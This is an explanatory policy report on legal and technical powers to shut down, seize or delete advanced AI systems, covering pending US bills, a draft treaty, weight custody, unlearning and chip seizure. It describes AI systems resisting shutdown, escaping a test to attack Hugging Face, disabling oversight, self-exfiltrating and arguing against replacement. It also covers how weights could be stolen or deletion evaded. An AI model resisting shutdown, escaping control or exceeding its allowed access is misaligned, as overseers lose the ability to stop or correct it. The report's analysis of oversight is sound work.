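In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House and settled a framework for these reviews, but the government kept the framework private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers outside the leading group complained. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy might be justified for the tests, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to justify for the procedure, because a company that has not seen the rules cannot know what might prompt the next letter from the government.

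The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, also relies on voluntary action. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee supervise the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

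An auditor who finds a dangerous model under the Accord reports to the company's own board committee, which is responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problem. The Accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop the model. A developer that advertised these controls to its customers but did not have them might still face the same kind of deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission that led to Everalbum deleting its models.

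## Bills that would let the state shut down or destroy advanced AI

The Accord includes no power to stop a model. Several American bills would create one, but none of them is law. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down an AI system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, would have a new department oversee the destruction of some systems. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

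### A shutdown order from start to finish

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains software for electricity suppliers, and the agent is expensive and profitable enough for the AI Kill Switch Act to apply. On 1 March, an engineer tells the agent to shut down. Instead, it rewrites the program that would have stopped it and keeps working.

The Secretary could act because this is a "covered incident". The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds:

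- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

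The bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a system that removes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but the definition is not limited to them. Read literally, it could also cover a shopping agent that ignores its budget to get faster delivery.

The company would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, which puts the deadline at 16 March or later, but the Secretary could act before receiving the report. The Secretary would work through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto an order. The bill does not set a standard of proof for deciding whether an incident has occurred, and the company would not get a hearing before an order.

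An order from the Secretary must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary could order a company to use any of the required shutdown controls, from suspending only electricity suppliers' accounts to shutting down the whole system. When writing the rules on these controls, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder ones, such as slowing a system down, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

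That last option could matter a great deal to an electricity supplier. But the bill requires the Secretary to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure only when writing the rules, not when issuing an order. A careful Secretary would presumably consider it anyway.

Once it receives the order, the company must preserve the model weights and the system's operating records, warn its customers as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and send Congress a report on the incident. The bill sets no deadline for either task and no end date for the order, and it does not specify what the company must do to have the order lifted.

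The company has until noon on 5 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit until 2 May, apparently without going to the Secretary first. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not remove that power.

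After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed the order. The maximum for other violations, such as not having a shutdown control, is $2 million a day. Even the higher fine might not make the largest developers comply, because a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system makes more than $20 million a day from it and might prefer to pay. The Attorney General could then sue, and defying a court's order would be much riskier than paying a fine.

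A provision near the end of the bill could undermine all this. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but if a software bug made the off switch fail, the company could apparently avoid any penalty by repairing the switch within that time.

The timetable is also odd, because the Secretary would have to require companies to have shutdown controls within 90 days of enactment but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

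### Incidents outside the Kill Switch bill

Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the bill's wording does not fit either event well.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not count as a covered incident, because it happened during a test and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill partly supports this argument, because it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would say that its agents were still working on the task it had set them.

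Some exclusion of this kind makes sense because developers would have less reason to test for deception if finding it risked a shutdown. Congress could exclude only what happens inside the test environment, which would protect honest testing without exempting escapes.

The bill would be even harder to apply to Fable 5. Amazon's researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, but there is no evidence that the model hid anything, resisted a shutdown or hurt anyone. The Secretary would have to argue that a model pursues an unintended goal whenever a user tricks it into helping with something the developer forbids. Even if a court accepted that, Fable 5 might not meet the bill's revenue test, which is based on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 had been public for only three days and did not exist in that year. A new model would stay outside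 the bill until at least the January after its release, unless all of Anthropic's Claude models counted as one technology or the Secretary closed this gap in the yearly update of the definitions.

Non-commercial systems are exempt no matter how they behave. A university that ran a very powerful model only for its own research would not have to maintain an off switch, and the Secretary could not order a shutdown if the model began copying itself to other machines. A criminal who ran stolen weights to commit fraud would not qualify for this exemption, but would probably fail the revenue test.

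### The case for an off switch

The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. They argue that the government needs clear authority and a clear process, which it lacked when it acted against Fable 5. The bill is an improvement on this point, especially because it gives the company a way to go to court.

Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. As the office describes it, the poll was about whether a shutdown switch should exist, and people who want one may disagree about whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should control it.

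Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that developers would benefit too, because customers will trust a system with more important work if somebody can stop it. That may well be true, but it is a stronger reason for companies to build an off switch voluntarily than for the law to require one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. These results are a good reason to have the switch ready, but under the bill, the same behaviour in a test would not allow the Secretary to use the switch.

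An off switch also creates a security risk, because anyone who gained control of it could interrupt every business that relied on the system. A company would have to guard it about as carefully as the weights. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether officials had used the power fairly, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit.

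### Destroying superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the state much wider powers. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to send the department their plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it, as Roll Call reported.

The department's powers over existing systems seem to have three levels. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Finally, the department would supervise the destruction of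 any superintelligence.

Removing a capability would be the most attractive option for a developer because it would preserve the rest of the model, but it is hard to check that the capability is gone. Developers can train a model to refuse to hack into computers, but that may only suppress the ability, and later training or a clever prompt can sometimes bring it back. The department would have to decide how much testing was enough before a company could return the model to use.

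Neither the sponsors' summary nor the published accounts of the introduced bill explain how destruction would work. The word "supervise" suggests that the company would destroy the system while officials watched. Making a system inoperative would not necessarily destroy it, because the weights could survive. A destruction order would have to specify whether it covered backups, earlier versions saved during training and smaller models distilled from the original.

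#### The corporate death penalty

Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, written before the bill was released, explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. According to Tom's Guide, under the introduced version a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

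The two accounts may be compatible. American companies usually get their charters from a state such as Delaware, so a federal department could not ordinarily cancel one. But Reason refers to "federally chartered AI companies" when discussing the bill's criminal penalties, which suggests that developers would need a federal charter that the government could revoke.

Closing a company could make it harder to destroy its models. The engineers who know where the copies are would lose their jobs, and creditors might claim the hardware. Forfeiture could also make the government the owner of the weights that the bill is meant to destroy. The department would therefore need to destroy the models before the company closed, or keep enough of the company's staff to finish the work.

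Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms could apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals with no tie to a company. The second group could presumably include an engineer who left a developer and continued its banned project at home.

### Support for the ban and objections to it

The sponsors mainly argue that developers have admitted they do not fully understand or control what they are building. Bernie Sanders's office describes an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and complains that none of the companies had done anything meaningful to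 honour them.

OpenAI later paused training, which weakens that complaint, but the sponsors object to companies making such decisions for themselves. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance.

Some of the developers' employees agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, was less pessimistic but also supported the bill, because he thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly.

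Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research and lower the cost of living. This objection is strongest against the pause and the list of banned capabilities, which could affect systems people already use. It is weaker against the ban on superintelligence, since Casar also wants medical breakthroughs and thinks less powerful AI can provide them. They disagree partly about how far medicine can advance without superintelligence, which nobody knows yet.

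The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports creating an AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The bill's sponsors also want international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the Kill Switch bill but did not endorse this one. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Such groups can support the Kill Switch bill because it lets development continue.

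The Associated Press considered the ban unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and the bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Casar thinks the "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might win some Republican votes in the next Congress. President Trump would probably resist even this narrower bill, since he describes AI as a race the United States must win.

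### Access to the weights without a shutdown power

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, and it went to the commerce committee. Legisletter's page on the bill lists no debate on the Senate floor.

The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights. They could not release a system, even as an open-weight model, unless they complied. A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, even if it had acted in good faith. The figures in the Kill Switch bill, by contrast, are maximums.

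The department could not order a developer to shut down or destroy a running system. A developer that cooperated could release its model even if it did badly on the tests. The government would get a copy of the weights and the developer would keep its own, as when police copy a disk under a warrant. Officials could then examine the model directly, but foreign intelligence services would have another place to steal it from.

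Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The testing programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one. Nationalisation would be a more complete seizure than anything in the Kill Switch bill, but Congress would have to pass another law to authorise it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

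The idea may survive even if this bill lapses. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a wider proposal that also covers children's safety online and includes an Energy Department programme of the same name.

### Earlier designs from California and the Center for AI Policy

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required a developer, before training a model it covered, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training and every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to state in its safety plan when it would order a shutdown. When carrying one out, it would have had to take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure.

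SB 1047 left the decision to shut down a model with the developer. The state's attorney general could sue over violations and ask a court for an injunction. An earlier draft would have let a court order the deletion of the model and its weights, but the final bill did not mention deletion.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that people would hesitate to build on an open-weight model if its developer might later shut it down. The final wording answered much of this objection because the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. This also meant that the developer could not stop those copies in an emergency. In his veto message, Newsom made the broader criticism that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. SB 53, which California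 passed a year later, does not require developers to be able to shut down their models.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would sort AI systems into four tiers, from low to extremely high concern, require permits for work on the more dangerous ones, and give officials emergency powers. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it. With a permit system, officials would already know who had a dangerous model and where it was running when an emergency began. But developers would need permission even for work that might never cause an emergency.

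| Bill | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | Strongest measure | Review | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | A covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Full shutdown | Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | The company preserves them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pending | Superintelligence or a listed capability | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Destruction | Not described in the sponsors' summary | Destroyed if superintelligent; otherwise perhaps modified or forfeited |
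| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Pending | Refusal to cooperate with testing | Secretary of Energy requests access | Ban on release | No special procedure | The government can demand a copy |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Conditions in the developer's safety plan, or a violation | Developer, or a court | Full shutdown | Ordinary courts | The developer keeps them |

### A draft international agreement

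No American statute could order a shutdown in a country that refused to cooperate. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty to address this. No government has adopted it. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above a certain size, set well below the thresholds in current law, and move AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

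The draft also allows "protective actions" against a country or group that is about to develop superintelligence, even if it never signed the treaty. A member would need credible evidence, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Unless the danger was too urgent, members would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips, or use military force to disable or destroy its hardware.

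The reasoning is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a treaty would fail at its main purpose if it could not stop countries that hadn't joined. An attacker who targets hardware also doesn't need to find every copy of the weights, though a surviving copy could run on other chips.

A government could attack another country because it misread the evidence. Training a superintelligence and training a permitted model might look much the same from outside a data centre, and if the attacked country had nuclear weapons, it might retaliate before anyone had established which it had been training. The treaty's inspections are supposed to make such mistakes less likely, but they would give members the least information about countries that had refused to join.

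## Copies, custody and proof of deletion

An order to destroy a model works only if somebody can find every copy of its weights, and even a very large model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits (10^10 bits) per second can send the whole model in

(8 × 10^12) ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

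or about 13 minutes. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In that time, a developer could send six full copies of a trillion-parameter model over one such link. A single copy also fits on a drive the size of a phone.

### Copies and what outlives them

Most extra copies exist for ordinary reasons. Developers back up their weights, save earlier versions during training and keep copies in several cloud regions to serve users nearby. Some business customers hold a copy on servers they control. A developer complying with a deletion order can delete its own copies but has to ask these customers to delete theirs, and the court may need to issue a separate order against a customer that refuses.

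The developer may not know about every copy. An employee could have taken one, as Linwei Ding took Google's chip files, or a hacker could have stolen one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and grades defences from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. Developers do not publish their level, so this is one person's guess, but if it is right, a foreign intelligence service could have a copy without the developer's knowledge.

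Derivatives are harder to find than copies. A customer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular task) gets a different file with most of the original's abilities. The Everalbum order would have covered such derivatives because it applied to any model developed even partly from the misused data, but an order that named only one file would not.

A distilled model can also survive the deletion of the original, and its developer may never have had the original weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that could have made distillation cheaper by letting researchers move reasoning from one model to another. An authority could try to extend a deletion order to distilled models, but it would have to prove where their training text came from.

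Deleting a model also does not remove what the staff know about training it. A later RAND report calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and says it is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation. Because training keeps getting cheaper, the staff could later build an equally good model for less than the first one cost. An authority that wants to stop a company from having an ability therefore also needs to ban it from replacing the model, as in the Rite Aid order.

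### Open-weight models

Microsoft could not recall its open-weight model WizardLM 2 after releasing it in 2024. According to *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024), the company took the model down soon after release because nobody had tested it for toxic output, but people had already downloaded and reshared it under a licence that Microsoft could not withdraw.

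Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that would let a developer add restrictions or revoke permission to use a model. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply (30 days in one example). Anyone who had passed the model on would have to notify the recipients. The licence would give a developer grounds to sue a company that kept using a withdrawn model. It would not help against a criminal who ignores licences, and it would not cover models already released under ordinary terms.

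The developer also loses its other controls. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can remove these models' safety limits and run them on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do. An American court could order a website to remove the files, but an injunction generally binds only the parties, their agents and people acting together with them, so it would not cover a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

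A recall could do harm if only law-abiding users complied. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, opposed a ban on open weights, arguing partly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is a reason to be careful about ordering a recall, though it does not show that every model is safe to publish.

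For these models, an authority has its best chance to intervene before release. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personal data. It treats released weights as impossible to withdraw, even if shared with only one known partner, so any evidence that the model protects people's data has to exist before release.

### Proving that a model is gone

Current deletion orders rely on the company's own sworn statement, as Everalbum's did. That statement carries some weight, because lying under oath is a crime and an employee who knows about a hidden copy may report it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of claim about AI. But a company can also honestly swear that it has deleted everything and be wrong.

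An inspector with access to the company's machines could start with the storage logs, which record when someone created, copied or deleted a file. The inspector can use them to confirm that the company deleted the copies it listed. They are less useful if the company is dishonest, because it usually runs the logging system and could alter the records. The logs also don't record activity on a drive while it is disconnected.

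The inspector could also search for the file's hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a search can find exact copies under any name. However, changing a single parameter changes the hash, so the search will not find a copy if someone has encrypted the weights or rounded them to save space.

Access records show who opened the weights, and network records show how much data left the building. A terabyte leaving in 13 minutes would be easy to notice. A thief who spread the same transfer over 30 days would need only about 3 megabits per second, roughly what one video stream uses.

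Chip use is another kind of evidence, because a model needs computing power to run. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. The method suits training, which uses enormous numbers of chip-hours. A few hidden runs of a finished model would be much harder to notice, and the method cannot detect a stored copy, which uses no chips.

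None of these checks can establish with certainty that no copy exists. One surviving copy disproves a deletion, but an empty disk proves only that the copy is not on that disk. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has hidden a copy, and that a search would find it nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a hidden copy exists falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

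That may be acceptable for a shopping model but too high for one that could help make a biological weapon. The calculation also covers only the places the inspector searched, so it doesn't account for a copy that a thief took abroad two years ago.

Inspectors would have a better chance if they began before anyone ordered a deletion. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring that centre closely. They also discuss limiting data flow between groups of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer questions in text but cannot be combined for a large training run. A similar limit on data leaving the building would slow theft. At 10 megabits per second, a thief using the whole connection would need more than nine days to copy out a terabyte.

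### Machine unlearning

A company facing deletion of its model may offer machine unlearning instead, so that it can keep the rest of the model. Ideally, the model then behaves as if its developer had never trained it on the data in question.

Training a new model from scratch on the remaining data achieves this, but it can cost as much as the original. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper method that developers must set up before training. The developer splits the data into portions, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To remove data, the developer retrains or drops only the small models that used it. In tests on image classification, removing an item cost as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but the combined model made more mistakes. If the unlawful data is spread across every portion, the developer has to retrain everything.

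Most unlearning methods for chatbots and image generators adjust a finished model or filter its outputs. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that policymakers confuse two aims, removal and suppression. Removal produces a model as if it had never been trained on certain data, while suppression makes certain outputs less likely. A filter that blocks a person's phone number only suppresses it, so the filter would not satisfy a law that required removal.

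Removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will stay out of the model's outputs either. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. Preventing dangerous outputs is harder still, since a model can work out dangerous chemistry from harmless school chemistry, and a user can paste the missing facts into a prompt. Bogen and colleagues conclude that courts should judge whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than expect perfect results. This is sensible for a privacy complaint, but much less reassuring if one failure could kill thousands of people.

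Later experiments mostly support their doubts. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to a 6-billion-parameter model, then briefly retrained it on the material it was supposed to have forgotten. The model had originally scored 78.9% on that material. Unlearning lowered the score, but retraining brought it back to about 77% for two of the methods.

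The researchers also found that training on unrelated text could restore the lost performance, though more slowly, and that the model's internal representations had often changed little. Both findings suggest that unlearning had hidden the knowledge, and that the model was not simply learning the same material again. Xu and colleagues did find one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so permanent removal may be possible, but nobody can yet count on it.

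Even a developer that succeeds has to prove it. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods on whether the model forgot the data, kept its other knowledge, hid from outsiders which data it had forgotten, and gave the developer evidence of the deletion. No method passed all four tests. The evidence came from comparing the original model with the altered one. For an answer of n tokens, the researchers computed

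G = (1/n) × Σ [log p₀(token) − log pᵤ(token)],

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives each token and pᵤ is the probability after unlearning. A high G means that the original finds the answer likely and the altered model does not. If G is high for the deleted data and close to zero for the rest, the developer can point to a specific change.

Tiwary and colleagues improved the results by having the original model draft each answer and using a check on G to reject drafts that contain forgotten material. This could work well for suppression, but it could not satisfy an order to delete the original model, because that model still writes every answer. The proof also depends on keeping the model that the data's owner wanted changed.

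Cryptography might let a developer prove, without revealing the model's weights, that it had carried out an unlearning procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such a proof would not show that the developer is serving the updated model to its users. Users would also have to check every later update to make sure their data had not returned.

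Some lawyers and engineers think unlearning doesn't address the wrong when the training itself was wrongful. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, assume for the sake of argument that unlearning works perfectly, and still conclude that it cannot undo unlawful copying. They compare a developer that deletes its data to a thief who returns stolen goods. They argue that remedies may sometimes have to extend to the model itself.

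The argument holds only if the training was unlawful, and courts do not always find that it was, as the fair-use ruling in Bartz shows. It also treats liability and remedy as the same question. A thief who returns the goods is still guilty but no longer has them, and a judge may reasonably be more lenient with a developer that has removed the copied material. But given the experiments, the judge should ask for better evidence of removal than the model's failure to repeat the material when asked.

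### Custody of seized weights

An authority that manages to collect the weights must decide whether to keep them. They may be the best evidence of what the model could do and whether it hid its abilities, and the owner may need them to contest the case. Keeping a copy also makes a mistaken order reversible. The argument for destroying them is that any surviving copy can leak, which matters more the more dangerous the model is.

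The Kill Switch bill favours preservation, while the Sanders and Casar bill favours destruction. Existing rules offer little guidance. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed fully specifies what must be preserved after a system is stopped.

Few organisations could store such a file safely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest of five security levels, at which a data centre could plausibly resist the world's most capable state hackers. Developers need that protection while the weights are in use on thousands of chips. A court could keep its copy on an encrypted drive with no network connection, which is much easier to defend. But investigators would eventually want to run the model, and would then need a secure data centre too.

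Governments have lost dangerous software before. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. A government store of seized weights would attract the same kind of thief, and one break-in could expose several developers' models.

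A government might also use what it has seized. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, custody of Claude's weights would have given the Pentagon a way around the company's refusal. A custody order could reduce this danger by allowing only court-approved tests and requiring a record of each one. Alternatively, the developer could keep the encrypted weights and a court could hold the key, so that neither could run the model alone. This works only if no unencrypted copy survives, which is also hard to prove.

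Developers may have their own reasons to keep old models. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for as long as the company exists. It cited users who prefer particular models, the value of old models for research, and, as the most speculative consideration, the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. Anthropic first applied its full retirement process to Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

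In the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic makes an exception to this promise for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. The company also says it will try to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist. A law that dissolved a developer would therefore need to state clearly what happens to its stored models, or the people closing the company might pass them to someone else.

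Anthropic's remaining reason for preserving weights is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it misbehaved when the test left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that preservation will make retirement less likely to provoke such behaviour. If it does, an AI agent might also resist an order for storage less than an order for destruction. Fictional tests are weak evidence for this, and an authority should not rely on a dangerous agent's cooperation anyway.

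### Seizing the chips instead

Because weights are hard to collect, an authority may prefer to take the hardware. Scher and Thiergart also think inspectors should track chips rather than look for secret data centres, which may be difficult to detect.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and 16 would leave some room for its calculations. At 16 chips per copy, the developer could run 625 copies at once, but only one if officers took all but 16 chips.

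The seizure would hurt training far more. A training run of 25 million chip-hours takes about 104 days on 10,000 chips and about 178 years on 16. Taking chips is therefore a good way to stop a developer from building its next model or running thousands of agents. It does little to stop a single copy from breaking into a network, since the owner could rent 16 chips elsewhere for a few dollars an hour each.

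Officers also need to know which machines to take. The chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the weights usually remain on separate storage servers, so taking only the chips leaves the developer with the model. Cutting the power before copying the memory may also destroy evidence of what an agent was doing.

A developer could respond by spreading its work over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may let separate groups of about 5,000 chips work together on a large run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Seizing one site would then slow the training without ending it.

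Controls built into the hardware might one day make physical removal unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could record the contents of the chip's memory and restrict which other chips it connects to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An authority could use such a device to break up a training cluster while leaving the chips with their owner, but only if the chips already had it.

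## Stopping systems spread across operators and countries

An authority can seize chips or delete weights only if it knows who has them. A running AI agent often depends on several companies, sometimes in several countries, and each company controls only part of what the agent does.

### One task, several operators

Suppose a hospital in France uses an agent to reorder medicines. The agent's program runs on a server that the hospital rents from a cloud provider in Ireland. For each decision, the program sends a request to a model on an American developer's servers. The model replies with text, such as an instruction to order 200 vials of an anaesthetic, and the program carries it out through the supplier's ordering system and the hospital's bank. One night the agent misreads a stock figure and starts placing the same order every few minutes.

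Several companies could intervene. The table adapts an analysis by Perez of the points at which someone can halt an agent.

| Stop | What it ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer blocks the hospital's account | This model's decisions for the hospital | The program, which may finish instructions it already has or switch to another model |
| The developer shuts down the model | Its decisions for every customer | The program, as above |
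| The cloud provider shuts down the server | The program on that server | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
| The hospital revokes the agent's passwords | Its access to the bank and the supplier | The program and the model, which may try another route |
| The supplier blocks the agent | New orders to that supplier | Orders to other suppliers |
| A data centre cuts the power | Everything running in that building | Work on machines elsewhere |

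Stopping the agent in any of these ways does not cancel the orders it has already placed. The supplier will ship them unless somebody calls to cancel, and the bank may be unable to reverse the payments.

In this example, the hospital should probably start by revoking the passwords. As Perez points out, a model only produces text, and nothing happens until a program acts on it. That program is ordinary software, so revoking its access works whatever the model writes.

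The law does little to make these companies act together. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the original supplier's duties. The duty to act can therefore pass to a company that is less able to stop the model. The Act also requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its components to agree in writing on technical access, but it does not mention any duty to help each other stop the system.

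Someone could also misuse a stop command. In one case Perez describes, a stranger only changed a display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed the stranger its administrator rights. Something outside the agent therefore has to check who is giving the order.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

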